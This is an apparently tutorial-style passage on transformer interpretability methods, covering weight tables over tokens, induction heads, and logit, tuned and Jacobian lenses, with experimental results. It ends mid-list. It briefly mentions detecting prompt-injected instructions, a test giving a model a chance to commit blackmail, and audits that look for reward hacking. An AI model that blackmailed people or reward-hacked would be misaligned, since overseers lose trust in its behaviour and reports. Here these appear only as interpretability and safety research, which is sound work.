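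Hyper-connections, the scheme behind DeepSeek-V4's parallel streams, also widen the residual stream without enlarging the embedding table, since the rows normally start as copies of one embedding. A layer in a trained model typically uses about two of the four rows, but this doesn't show how many the model needs. A comparable test would vary the number of rows while keeping parameters, data and compute nearly constant. Another version could then be trained with rows that start from different learned embeddings, to show whether a richer starting state adds anything beyond the extra width.

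## Write the weights as tables over tokens

A head's weight matrices are hard to interpret because their rows and columns stand for coordinates of the residual stream, which mean nothing by themselves. Multiplying by W_E on the side that reads from the stream and by W_U on the side that writes to it gives a table with one entry for each pair of tokens. Computing the table doesn't require running the model on any text. Changing the stream's axes leaves the table the same, because the change cancels when a matrix that writes to the stream is multiplied by one that reads from it.

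### Expand a one-layer model into paths

Start with a model that has one attention layer, no MLP and no normalisation. Let W_OV = W_O W_V, the d-by-d matrix that turns an attended state into what a head writes. If α_ij is the weight with which a head at position i attends to position j, and x_j is the one-hot vector of the token there, the logits at position i are

logits_i = W_U W_E x_i + Σ_heads Σ_j α_ij W_U W_OV W_E x_j

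Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion. The first term is the direct path, the only term in a model with no layers. Every other term is a path from one token through one head to the output.

The attention weights depend on the tokens too. With W_QK = W_QᵀW_K, the dot product of the query at position i and the key at position j is

x_iᵀ W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E x_j

Each head therefore has two V-by-V tables. The attention table, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, contains the score for each pair of current and attended tokens, before scaling and the softmax. The output table, W_U W_OV W_E, contains how much attending to each token changes each logit. If we fix the attention weights at their values for a given text, the logits are a linear function of the tokens.

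In GPT-2, each table has billions of entries, but its rank is at most the head width, usually 64. Keeping the factors separate and computing only the rows one needs takes less memory and computation.

### A head that copies

Give the untied three-token model a head with

W_OV = [[−1, 1], [−1, 0]]

Multiplying this matrix by each embedding gives the vectors the head writes to the residual stream, and multiplying those vectors by W_U gives the nine entries of the output table.

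| Attended token | Head writes | Logit of A | Logit of B | Logit of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 0) | (−1, −1) | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| B (0, 1) | (1, 0) | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| C (−1, −1) | (0, 1) | −1 | 0 | 1 |

In every row, the attended token has the highest logit, so the head copies whatever it attends to.

Suppose W_QK is the identity matrix, so each attention score is the dot product of two embeddings. After "B A", the current token A has a score of 0 with B and 1 with itself, so the attention weights are 27 and 73 percent. The head adds (1.19, −0.46, −0.73) to the logits of A, B and C, and the direct path adds (−1, 1, 0), so the model still predicts B. After "A A", all the attention goes to A. The head adds (2, −1, −1), and the model now predicts A.

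In trained one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues used the two tables to find three-token patterns, in which an earlier token and the current one together promote a next token. They also used the tables to explain a kind of error. If one head promotes "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at", it must also promote "bay" after "keep … in", because the output table for "keep" doesn't depend on the current token.

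### Test for copying with eigenvalues

The tables have billions of entries, too many to read, so it helps to summarize them with eigenvectors and eigenvalues. An eigenvector of the output table is a combination of tokens whose effect on the logits is a multiple of the same combination, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. If the eigenvalue is positive, the tokens in the combination tend to promote themselves and each other.

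In the toy table, the combination (2, −1, −1) has eigenvalue 3 and (0, 1, −1) has eigenvalue 1. The third eigenvalue is 0, because the three embeddings sum to zero. Both nonzero eigenvalues are positive, which agrees with the copying visible in the table.

AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so for a real model one can analyse W_V W_E W_U W_O, which is only 64 by 64 for a typical head, instead of the V-by-V table. In the toy model, the corresponding small matrix W_OV W_E W_U is [[2, 1], [1, 2]], with eigenvalues 3 and 1.

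By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were mostly copying, and Elhage and colleagues confirmed this by inspecting the tables. Random matrices would have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also warns that positive eigenvalues don't guarantee copying. Suppose attending to token 1 changes the logits of tokens 1 and 2 by 4 and −2, and attending to token 2 changes them by 3 and −1. The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, yet attending to token 2 lowers token 2's logit and raises token 1's. It is therefore worth also counting how often attending to a token raises that token's logit more than any other. It is best to subtract the mean row of W_U from all its rows first, which doesn't affect the predictions but can change the eigenvalues.

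### Multiply weights from different layers

A head in the second layer reads the embeddings plus everything the first layer wrote. What a first-layer head writes can enter its queries, its keys or its values. For the keys, the relevant table is

W_Eᵀ W_QK⁽²⁾ W_OV⁽¹⁾ W_E

where the numbers mark the layers. Its entry for tokens a and b is the score that a current token a gives to a position where the first-layer head has brought in b.

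If the first-layer head always attends to the previous token, and this table has its largest entries where a equals b, then the second-layer head attends to positions right after an earlier occurrence of the current token. If its output table copies the token it attends to, the head predicts that whatever followed the current token last time will follow it again. Elhage and colleagues named such heads induction heads. In their two-layer model, both tables had strongly positive eigenvalues for every induction head, as this mechanism requires.

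To find connected heads, they computed the Frobenius norm of the product (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and divided it by the norms of the two factors. Unrelated random matrices give a ratio of about 1/√d. A bug affected the original diagram. The code reordered the factors in a way that preserves eigenvalues but not this norm. The corrected diagram still shows the link to the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. The norm depends on the choice of axes, so the table over tokens is better evidence of what a connection does.

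Path expansion becomes impractical in deep models. At each layer, a path can go through one of the heads or skip them all. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, so it has 13¹² paths (about 23 trillion) even without counting the MLPs. The MLPs' nonlinearity also prevents a full expansion, because a unit's response to two inputs together isn't the sum of its responses to each one alone.

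### Read MLP units and whole models as words

An MLP unit's read vector w and write vector c can still be interpreted separately. The dot products of w with the token embeddings show which tokens would activate the unit, and multiplying c by W_U shows which tokens it promotes. In the toy model, a unit with w = c = (1, 0) responds to A and adds (−1, 1, 0) to the logits, so it implements the rule "after A, predict B".

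Mor Geva and colleagues introduced this reading for trained models. According to Molina's *Traveling Words* (2023), they first had human experts look for patterns in the texts that most activated the units of a 16-layer model. They then showed that many write vectors promote tokens with related meanings.

Dar and colleagues extended the method to all the weights of a transformer, mostly using GPT-2 medium. They listed the strongest token pairs for a few of the model's 384 heads and found themes such as gender and geography. They also looked for MLP units whose read and write vectors concern the same topic. The top 100 tokens for the two vectors had at least 15 in common in only about 5 percent of units, and the published examples come from this group.

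Their tests with controls are more informative. They compared two BERT models trained from different random seeds, matching layers by the similarity of their weights. When the weights were expressed over tokens, each layer mostly matched the same layer in the other model, whereas the matches between raw weights looked random. This is good evidence that the vocabulary provides coordinates that separately trained models share. In another test, they used the two embedding matrices to pass states from one GPT-2 model to the last layers of another, which they had trained to classify film reviews. Only 3 of 11 attempts beat chance, with about 70 percent accuracy.

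A later approach interprets singular vectors instead of individual units. The singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of terms that each read along one direction and write along another. Molina credits Beren Millidge and Sid Black with the 2022 observation that these directions give clearer token lists than a matrix's rows and columns. Molina then checked three layers of the smallest GPT-2 and found readable singular vectors in no heads in the first layer, one in the sixth, and 9 of 12 in the last. One last-layer head concerned jobs and industries, with pairs such as "Dairy" and "USDA".

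If two singular values are equal, any rotation of their two singular vectors is equally valid, so nearly equal values give unstable token lists. There are also at most d singular vectors, too few to separate all the features of a model that uses superposition. Reading only the top ones risks missing some of what the model learned. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2025) compared trained weights with random matrices and found signs of learning among both the largest and smallest singular values.

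### Score every head and test it on behaviour

Anyone who looks through thousands of token lists will find some that seem meaningful. Elhelo and Geva (2024) avoided this problem in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* by choosing 20 relations in advance, such as country to capital, and scoring every head in six models on them. A head's score is the share of word pairs for which the output table ranks the right answer among the top tokens (usually the top 10, but the top 25 for Llama 3.1).

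To test whether the scores predict what heads do, they ran the models on prompts such as "This is a document about England" and applied W_U to each head's actual output. In Llama 3.1 8B, the scores from the weights and the scores from the outputs correlated at 0.85 across heads for mapping a country to its capital. For mapping a word to its last letter, the correlation was 0.67 when each head could attend only to the word itself, but 0.36 with normal attention. The table describes what a head would do with a token, but the head may do something else in context.

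They also removed the highest-scoring heads and measured the model's accuracy on tasks that need the relation, along with control tasks.

| Relation | Accuracy before | Top heads removed | Random heads removed | Control tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% | 89%, 90% |
| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 20% | 82% | 92%, 63% |
| Word to first letter | 91% | 34% | 87% | 91%, 74% |
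| Copying | 100% | 68% | 100% | 95%, 88% |

The result for capitals is very clear. Removing the heads for comparatives also hurt the control tasks, so those heads evidently have other functions. Copying partly survived, so the model must have other ways to do it. Elhelo and Geva say that a head "implements" a relation if it scores at least 15 percent, a generous threshold because such a head may still fail on most of the pairs.

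They also show how much a list of top pairs depends on the ranking method. The largest entries of an output table tend to involve tokens with long embeddings, and may all come from a few tokens. They instead selected the tokens whose embeddings the head lengthens most relative to their original length, then listed the top outputs for those. In GPT-2 XL, the lists from the two methods overlapped by about 1 percent on average.

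### Split units that mix several topics

An MLP unit often responds to several unrelated topics, so its top tokens may reflect only one of them or a confusing mixture. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) addresses this with a method called ROTATE, which relies on the kurtosis of the V logits that a vector produces. High kurtosis means that the vector affects a few tokens strongly and the rest hardly at all. Units that earlier work had linked to a single concept typically had higher kurtosis than 90 percent of randomly chosen units in Llama 2 7B, and 95 percent in OLMo 7B.

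ROTATE starts from a unit's weight vector and searches for a nearby direction with higher kurtosis. It records that direction, masks the tokens that stand out in it, and repeats the search, 50 times in all. A language model then describes each direction, using its top tokens and the texts that best match it.

In the main test, a language model writes 40 new examples that fit a description and 40 that don't, and the direction passes if the unit is significantly more active on the ones that fit. The comparison method takes its directions from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to express each state as a sum of a few learned directions.

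| Model and layer | ROTATE | Best autoencoder result | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18 | 71% | 49% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | 58% | 46% | 20% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 4 | 46% | 34% | 17% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 47% | 37% | 24% |

Avrahamy and colleagues also tried the obvious method on Gemma of taking a unit's top tokens, masking them, and taking the next ones. It did no better than chance. This result is the most direct evidence against trusting a raw list of top tokens to describe a unit.

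ROTATE's results are good but far from complete, since more than half of the directions in Gemma failed. Its descriptions also rely partly on activating texts, so the scores don't measure what the weights alone reveal. In a second test, the researchers removed a direction v from the read vector w, and the unit stopped responding to the texts assigned to v. Much of this follows from the algebra, because removing v lowers w·x by (w·v)(v·x) for a text with state x, and the researchers had assigned each text to the direction with the largest v·x.

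Other recent methods keep the singular vectors but test them on the model's behaviour. *Beyond Components* (2025) splits heads and MLPs into singular directions and studies those directions on standard tasks, such as working out which person in a sentence receives an object. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) pairs each reading direction in GPT-2's MLPs with a writing direction, and estimates how much each pair contributes to a prediction. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) instead studies transformers in which most weights are zero, and tests whether single weights can be understood across all the training text, not just on one task.

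### Correct for normalisation, position and depth

The division in normalisation can't change the order of the logits for one attended token in an output table, but it makes the rows for different attended tokens incomparable. In an attention table, it can change which token has the highest score. Normalising every column of W_E before computing the tables corrects for the division exactly in the first layer of a rotary model. For later layers, one can fold in the layer's gains and use typical scales recorded on ordinary text.

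Rotary encodings also affect the attention table. They turn W_QᵀW_K into W_QᵀR W_K, where the rotation R depends on the distance between the two tokens, so each distance has its own table. The plain W_QK describes only how strongly a position attends to itself.

Depth is a bigger problem, because later heads no longer read raw embeddings. Molina normalised GPT-2's embeddings with each layer's parameters and computed attention tables for common nouns. Some first-layer heads matched a word with itself, and others matched it with words that often precede it, such as "battery" for "life". The two deeper layers showed no clear pattern, so correcting for normalisation isn't enough.

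One partial remedy is to use effective embeddings as the input. *Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention* (2024) does this for output tables, using the version that skips attention, and reports that it works better. The paper used it to identify a head in layer 16 that maps objects to their categories. Such an embedding still contains nothing from earlier tokens, so it can't represent what previous heads have copied from them. Representing that requires products of weights across layers or states from real text.

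### Use the right matrix on each side

In an untied model, using W_E on both sides can give a wrong answer. If we replace W_U with W_Eᵀ in the toy model, the copying head seems to promote C when it attends to A, A when it attends to B, and B when it attends to C. The nonzero eigenvalues change from 3 and 1 to −1 ± 1.41i, so the eigenvalue test no longer detects copying. The correct output table is W_U W_OV W_E, which Elhelo and Geva use throughout.

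The choice is harder for read vectors in late layers, where the states resemble outputs more than inputs. Because of this resemblance, Avrahamy and colleagues multiply Llama's read vectors by W_U and analyze only the middle and late layers. But both W_U and the read vectors read from the stream, so their products change when the stream's axes are stretched. Using the columns of W_U's pseudoinverse avoids this problem. But Dar and colleagues found that in GPT-2 medium, a short list of top tokens represents a vector poorly when the list is computed with a pseudoinverse, and they used the transpose instead. Neither choice is clearly right, so a late read vector's token list needs testing on text.

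Output tables can also mislead in tied models such as GPT-2, for a different reason. Molina added each head's output to the attended word's own embedding before looking up the nearest tokens. The resulting tables suggest that most first-layer heads in GPT-2 preserve that word, but the model's direct path already favours the current token, so a head that wrote nothing could produce the same result.

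### Checks to ask for

1. For a one-layer model, the path terms should add up to the model's actual logits. For a head in a deeper model, its table should predict the tokens that its real output promotes on text that the analyst did not select.
2. The analysis should cover all heads or units, or a random sample, and state how many gave no clear result.
3. People who label token lists should also see lists from random weights, without knowing which are which. If the method searches for meaningful directions, as ROTATE does, it should run the same search on random vectors, because it may find a sensible list near any starting point.
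4. The conclusion should hold for different list lengths and for both ways of ranking token pairs.
5. Removing the identified part should hurt the predicted behaviour more than removing equally many random parts from the same layers, and should leave unrelated tasks mostly intact.

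## Decode intermediate states into words

A lens turns a residual vector from inside the network into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It describes one state on one text, unlike tables over tokens, which describe what a component's weights could do on any text. The three lenses in common use all end by applying the model's own final normalisation and W_U, but they differ in what they do to the state before that.

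| Lens | Logits for a state h at layer l | What needs fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | W_U N(h) | Nothing |
| Tuned lens | W_U N(A_l h + b_l) | A matrix and a constant vector per layer, by training |
| Jacobian lens | W_U N(J_l h) | A matrix per layer, by averaging derivatives |

### The logit lens

The logit lens treats everything the later layers add as zero, so it assumes that a direction means the same thing at layer l as at the last layer.

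Decoding intermediate states into words often works in the largest GPT-2. *interpreting GPT* tracked the model's predictions across layers on a passage about GPT-3. After "an aut", an early prediction was "oreceptor", which later layers changed to the correct "oregressive". After "175", later layers replaced the early prediction "million" with a comma, but the text continued with "billion".

The architecture doesn't force the layers to use the same coordinates. A layer could subtract the state and write a rotated copy of it, later layers could learn to read the copy, and W_U would return nonsense at every layer before the last. nostalgebraist gives two reasons why trained models tend not to do this. First, a layer that writes nothing leaves the state unchanged, so the coordinates stay the same unless the model learns to change them. Second, weight decay penalises the squares of the weights,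 which favours gradual change. One layer with a weight of 12 incurs a penalty of 144, while twelve layers with a weight of 1 each incur a total of 12. These are only tendencies, and GPT-2 already goes against the second, because the input disappears abruptly after its first layer.

The lens works much less well in some other models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues found no interpretable top tokens before layer 21. To measure systematic bias, they also averaged each token's lens probability over many positions and compared it with the same average for the model's final predictions. If the early predictions were only uncertain, the two averages should roughly agree. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between them was 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits. A token can therefore rank high in a readout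 because the lens gives it a high probability at that layer whatever the text.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects two faults in the logit lens. The logit lens leaves out what the later layers would add to the state. If those additions have a large average, leaving them out gives the final normalisation an unusual input, so the tuned lens adds a constant b_l to make up for the missing average. It also uses a matrix A_l to correct for drift in the coordinates between layers. In Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues found that the covariance matrices of the states become less alike the further apart two layers are. Two outlier coordinates dominate these matrices from layer 4 on, but the drift remains after removing them.

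Training starts with A_l as the identity matrix and minimises the KL divergence between the model's final prediction and the lens's output. The model stays frozen, and its final predictions are the targets, so training needs no labelled data. The published recipe uses 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 66 million in total, and fits all layers in under an hour on one machine with eight A40 GPUs. For d = 4,096, each layer's map has 16.8 million parameters.

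The resulting predictions had lower perplexity than the logit lens's throughout, and much less bias. To check that the lens relies on the same information as the model, Belrose and colleagues searched for the direction whose removal changes the lens's output most, then repeated the search among directions at right angles to those already found. They removed a direction by setting the state's component along it to its average value. When they removed the same directions at layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. Every direction that was important for the lens's output was also important for the model's.

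A second test replaced the values along the ten most important directions with values from another text. The lens's output and the model's output changed in similar ways. The similarity was greater in later layers, and somewhat greater than for the logit lens.

These results are good evidence that the tuned lens predicts the output from information the model uses, but they don't show that its top words name what the state contains. For example, if a state represents Mars and the question is about the planet's colour, a lens that predicts the output very well would return "red" rather than "Mars".

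Decoding into words isn't always necessary either. Belrose and colleagues fed the tuned lens's predictions from each layer to anomaly detectors to find prompts with injected instructions. The detectors were perfect or nearly perfect on five of nine tasks. But a simpler detector that used the raw states from one middle layer did equally well on those five and better on two others, while the tuned lens did clearly better on one.

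### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, proposed replacing the trained map with an average derivative:

J_l = average of ∂h_L,t′ / ∂h_l,t

Here h_l,t is the state at layer l and position t, and the average runs over texts, positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards. Each entry of J_l measures how much one coordinate of a final state changes, on average, when one coordinate of the earlier state increases slightly. Including later positions captures words the model may produce some time after the current token. Averaging over texts removes effects specific to how one text uses a concept.

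Fitting takes three steps.

1. Run the model on a sequence of 128 tokens and store the states.
2. For each of the d coordinates of the final state, run a backward pass that gives the derivative of that coordinate, summed over positions, with respect to all earlier states. Averaging over the earlier positions gives one row of J_l for every layer.
3. Average the matrices over 1,000 sequences of ordinary text.

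For d = 4,096, this takes about 4 million backward passes, which can run in batches. Gurnee and colleagues found that ten sequences were enough to beat the other two lenses on their tests, which cuts the number of passes to about 41,000. Neel Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026) reports that fitting on four sequences took about an hour on eight H200 GPUs for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. After fitting, each reading requires one extra matrix multiplication.

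A token's lens vector is its row of W_U J_l. Apart from normalisation, the token's score is the dot product of this vector and the state. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues took derivatives up to the second-to-last layer, because including the last layer sometimes added noise. The method needs only derivatives and a residual stream. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) applies it to Mamba, a family of recurrent models.

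### One example with all three lenses

Suppose that, in the untied three-token model without normalisation, the remaining layers swap the two coordinates of any state and then add 2 to the first, turning (x, y) into (y + 2, x).

| State | Final state | Model's prediction | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | B | B | B | C |
| (0, 1) | (3, 0) | B | C | B | B |
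| (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | B | A | B | A |

The model predicts B every time because of the constant. A fully trained tuned lens reproduces the final states exactly, so its top token is also always B. The Jacobian lens drops the constant, whose derivative is zero, and shows how the states differ in the coordinates that W_U acts on. The logit lens also gives three different tokens, but it mixes up the first two because it doesn't account for the swap.

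The example shows one reason a Jacobian lens can be informative even when it predicts the next token badly. It also suggests a weakness. The lens multiplies the whole state by J_l, so any large vector that all states at that layer share may push up the same tokens in every readout.

Nanda explains that regression finds what the final state tends to contain when a concept is present, including anything later layers compute from it, whereas a derivative measures the effect of making the concept very slightly stronger, too small a change to set off further computation.

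This can't be the whole explanation. By Stein's lemma, which Gurnee and colleagues use for another purpose, if a function's inputs are Gaussian, its average derivative equals the least-squares regression coefficient, even if the function is nonlinear. So if the intermediate states were Gaussian and the final state depended only on them, regression and averaged derivatives would give the same matrix.

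The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens differ partly because of attention. For example, a feature might mark that a number is due, while a later head brings in "eight" from an earlier position regardless of that feature's strength. The tuned lens's regression links the feature to "eight", but the Jacobian lens's derivative does not. The tuned lens also trains only on the next token, while the Jacobian lens includes later ones. According to Nanda, including later tokens accounts for most of the Jacobian lens's measured advantage over the logit lens, since versions restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens.

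### Results on Claude models

Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In roughly the first third of its layers, the readouts were noisy and mostly uninterpretable. Between about 38 and 92 percent of the model's depth, they often named concepts that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In the last few layers, they became predictions of the next token.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" ranked high in the middle layers. To test whether this representation affects the answer, Gurnee and colleagues replaced it with "ant". They took the part of the state that lies in the plane of the two words' lens vectors and wrote it as a sum of multiples of those vectors. They then swapped the two multiples and left the rest of the state unchanged. For example, multiples of 3 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant" would become 0.5 and 3. The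 model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, the answer that fit the swapped-in word ranked first in 54 percent of trials in Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

(Unlike the readout, the swap depends on the choice of axes, because it uses a vector that reads from the stream as a direction to write in.)

Like the token embeddings, the lens vectors outnumber the dimensions, and combinations of them can usually represent any state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore approximated each state by a sum of positive multiples of a few lens vectors, usually no more than 25. This word-linked component explained at most 10 percent of the states' variance beyond what random directions explained.

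They then compared the influence of the word-linked component with that of the remainder. For the first test in the table, they built a vector for each concept from the model's states just before it answered "Tell me about [concept]". They split each vector into its word-linked component, which held 6 to 7 percent of the variance, and the remainder. They asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and swapped that item for another. For the second test, they split vectors for the unspoken middle step of 90 two-step questions.

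| What they swapped | Naming an item: new item in the top five | Two-step question: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Word-linked component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |

When they also held the relevant lens coordinates at their original values, the remainder's success fell to zero in the first test and 6 percent in the second. So most of its influence seems to pass through the word-linked directions in later layers. The 28 percent still shows that the lens misses part of what the model uses in reasoning, at least at the layer being read.

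The 10 percent figure is weaker evidence than the swaps, because shares of variance depend on the choice of axes and on outlier coordinates. A small share of the variance can contain either a large or a small share of the information.

A model can use information that doesn't show up in the readouts. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eleven passages with a fixed line width. When the model continued a passage, it broke its lines at about the right column, but the lens showed almost no numbers. Swapping the lens vectors of counts in the forties for those in the sixties didn't change where the lines broke. When they asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the readouts and the same swap changed the answer. A word's absence from the readouts is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using the concept.

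### Whether the tuned lens skips ahead

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the tuned lens tends to skip intermediate steps and go straight to the output. In one question, the answer was "red" and the intermediate step was "Mars". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38 percent of the model's depth onwards, while the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but it returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea" before about 58 percent of the depth.

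They scored the lenses on six sets of prompts, each with a known middle step that was neither in the prompt nor the predicted token. The Jacobian lens ranked these middle steps highest in all six. Its lead over the logit lens was small for two-step facts and word associations, but large for arithmetic, poetry, typing errors and prompts in several languages. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing in two sets. In those two sets, the position read came just before a full stop or a line break, so a lens could predict the next token well without showing the concept. For next-token prediction, the tuned lens was best and the Jacobian lens worst.

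The criticism is fair if the goal is to see intermediate steps, but the tuned lens does what it was trained to do. A more troubling finding is that, in the first third of Sonnet's layers, the lens had learned a matrix close to the identity, and nearly all its advantage over the logit lens came from the constant b_l, which is the same for every text. A low divergence at an early layer may therefore reflect only that the lens has learned which tokens are common. The matrix may also have stayed near the identity because training usually starts there.

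An outside example on an open model agrees with the comparison between the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. *J-Space* (2026) ran both on the 34-layer Gemma-3-4b with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it. This is a single prompt, chosen to illustrate the method.

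### Concepts that take more than one token

All three lenses score only single tokens. When Sonnet 4.5 read emails in a test that gave it a chance to commit blackmail, the Jacobian lens showed "black", and a reader had to guess the rest. For "photosynthesis", it showed only "phot". Gurnee and colleagues suspect that this limit also explains some of their failed swaps.

Their remedy is a template lens. They listed about 12,700 common words and, for each one, had Claude write short passages that the word would naturally complete. For each word, they averaged the states at the end of its passages, subtracted the average over all words, and multiplied the result by the inverse covariance matrix of the states. The resulting vector separates contexts in which the model is about to say the word from those in which it isn't.

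On 126 two-step questions whose middle steps took one to four tokens, the Jacobian lens got much worse as the words got longer, while the template lens did about equally well at all lengths. Swapping its Tchaikovsky and Beethoven vectors also changed the stated nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. However, the template lens needs a list of words in advance, and its vectors come from correlations, so they share some of the tuned lens's problems.

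Even a perfect list of words leaves out how the concepts relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could describe a spider with eight legs or the legs of eight spiders.

### What the critics and replications add

Anthropic published several invited commentaries alongside the 2026 paper. Most of the discussion in them concerns the paper's comparison with a theory of human consciousness, but two objections bear on the lens itself. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long point out that the lens selects directions by their effect on later states, so the directions' unusual influence could result from that selection and doesn't show that they form one system. This objection weakens the comparison between the word-linked component and the remainder more than it weakens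 the spider example, because influence alone doesn't explain why the swap produced the particular answer that fits an ant.

They also object that a token vocabulary distorts any count of concepts. "Dog", "DOG", " dog" and "chien" may each have a lens vector even if the model represents them as one concept, while "sheepdog" may have none. The estimate that about 25 lens vectors are active at once therefore doesn't mean that 25 concepts are. When Gurnee and colleagues had the model read lists of unrelated words, only one or two of the listed words ranked high at any layer.

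Nanda and two colleagues refitted the lens on Qwen 3.6 27B with 25 sequences. They reproduced the results for several languages and for typing errors, but not those for poetry and arithmetic, which they said might be due to their own mistakes or a weaker model. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle step. If the vectors for "France" and "Paris" overlap, swapping "France" may work only because it also moves "Paris". Gurnee and colleagues had tested this in Sonnet 4.5 and found that swaps of the middle step took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, by about 17 percent of the model's depth. Overlap is therefore an unlikely explanation in Sonnet 4.5, but it remains possible in Qwen.

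In an informal replication on the smallest GPT-2, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. The test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own top next token, using 60 prompts. The first fit used only 30 sequences, but this probably doesn't explain the result, since refitting with 150 changed little and ten were enough for Sonnet 4.5. The choice of measure matters more. The Jacobian lens isn't meant for next-token prediction, and it also came last on that measure in Claude. In addition, the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2.

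In a second measurement, which is harder to dismiss, the Jacobian lens at layer 9 also gave tokens up to five positions later log-probabilities 8 to 9 nats lower than the logit lens did. The Jacobian lens is supposed to pick up later words, but only on average over many texts, and log-probability heavily penalises a lens that ranks a related word above the exact one. A fairer test would use questions with known intermediate steps that GPT-2 can answer, if there are enough of them. Until someone runs that test, there is no good evidence that the Jacobian lens is worth fitting on models this small.

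In the same replication, leaving out the first 16 positions during fitting improved the average rank in early layers from about 8,300 to 1,900, and leaving out 32 improved it to about 400. Massive activations at the first positions may distort the average derivative. Nanda's group skipped the first four positions because of their large norms.

### Common tokens can make a lens look good

GPT-2's final LayerNorm adds a learned offset, so each token's score in a readout includes a constant that doesn't depend on the state being decoded. In the GPT-2 replication, these constants had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of token frequency. Much of the apparent success at the first layer came from ranking common tokens high. Subtracting the constants worsened the median rank of the model's next token at that layer from 43 to 910 for the logit lens, and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the Jacobian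 lens. A median rank of 40,992 is worse than a random ordering of the 50,257 tokens would give.

In another experiment in the replication, keeping only the largest 1 percent of the entries of J_l made the Jacobian lens "win" at 7 of 11 layers. This was misleading, because only nine different tokens ranked first across all 60 prompts, all filler such as commas and spaces.

Models with RMSNorm have no such offset, but a vector shared by all states can have the same effect. Tokens with long output vectors also cause errors, because their logits vary more and reach the top of a list more often by chance. Nanda suspects this could make English words look more prominent than their translations. The simplest correction is to record the average and standard deviation of each token's score on unrelated text at the same layer, then report how many standard deviations the observed score is above that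 average.

### Decoders that answer in sentences

Other methods describe a state in free text. The oldest inserts the state into a prompt and has the same model describe it. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about a state, using examples with known answers. A natural language autoencoder learns without known answers by writing a description of the state and then reconstructing the state from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction more accurate.

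Sentences can express what a list of tokens can't, such as who did what to whom, or a concept with no single-token name. Gurnee and colleagues note that these decoders require far more compute than a lens and may confabulate, producing plausible details with no basis in the state. An oracle can do this by learning which answers are likely for a given kind of text. An autoencoder's reconstruction error provides a partial check, but a good reconstruction doesn't show that every clause is accurate. One can test a clause by changing it and seeing whether the reconstructed state changes.

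Researchers have compared the two kinds of method mainly in audits, where an automated investigator tries to explain a model's odd behaviour. In one such test, which Nanda summarises in the 2026 paper, the Jacobian lens did moderately better than sparse autoencoders and about as well as natural language autoencoders in some settings, but much worse at finding reward hacking and unexpected switches of language. The correct explanations came partly from natural language autoencoders, so the test may favour those autoencoders.

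Nanda expects the lens to be most useful for suggesting hypotheses, with many false positives. This also seems true of the sentence decoders, perhaps more so, because readers are more likely to believe a fluent false sentence than an odd word in a list.

### Choose a lens and check it

| Question | First choice |
|---|---|
| What would the model predict if it stopped at this layer? | Tuned lens |
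| Which unspoken concept is present in the middle layers? | Jacobian lens, with the logit lens for comparison |
| What is happening in the last few layers? | Logit lens |
| Is one particular concept of several tokens present? | Template lens or a trained probe |
| How do several concepts relate? | A sentence decoder, followed by an independent test |
| What do the first layers contain? | A probe, since all three lenses are unreliable there |

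Whichever lens one uses, the following checks catch most of the errors described above.

1. Replace the fitted matrix with the identity and any constant with zero. The result should match the logit lens exactly. When building lens vectors for a model with RMSNorm, fold the final gain into W_U first, as *J-Comm* (2026) does.
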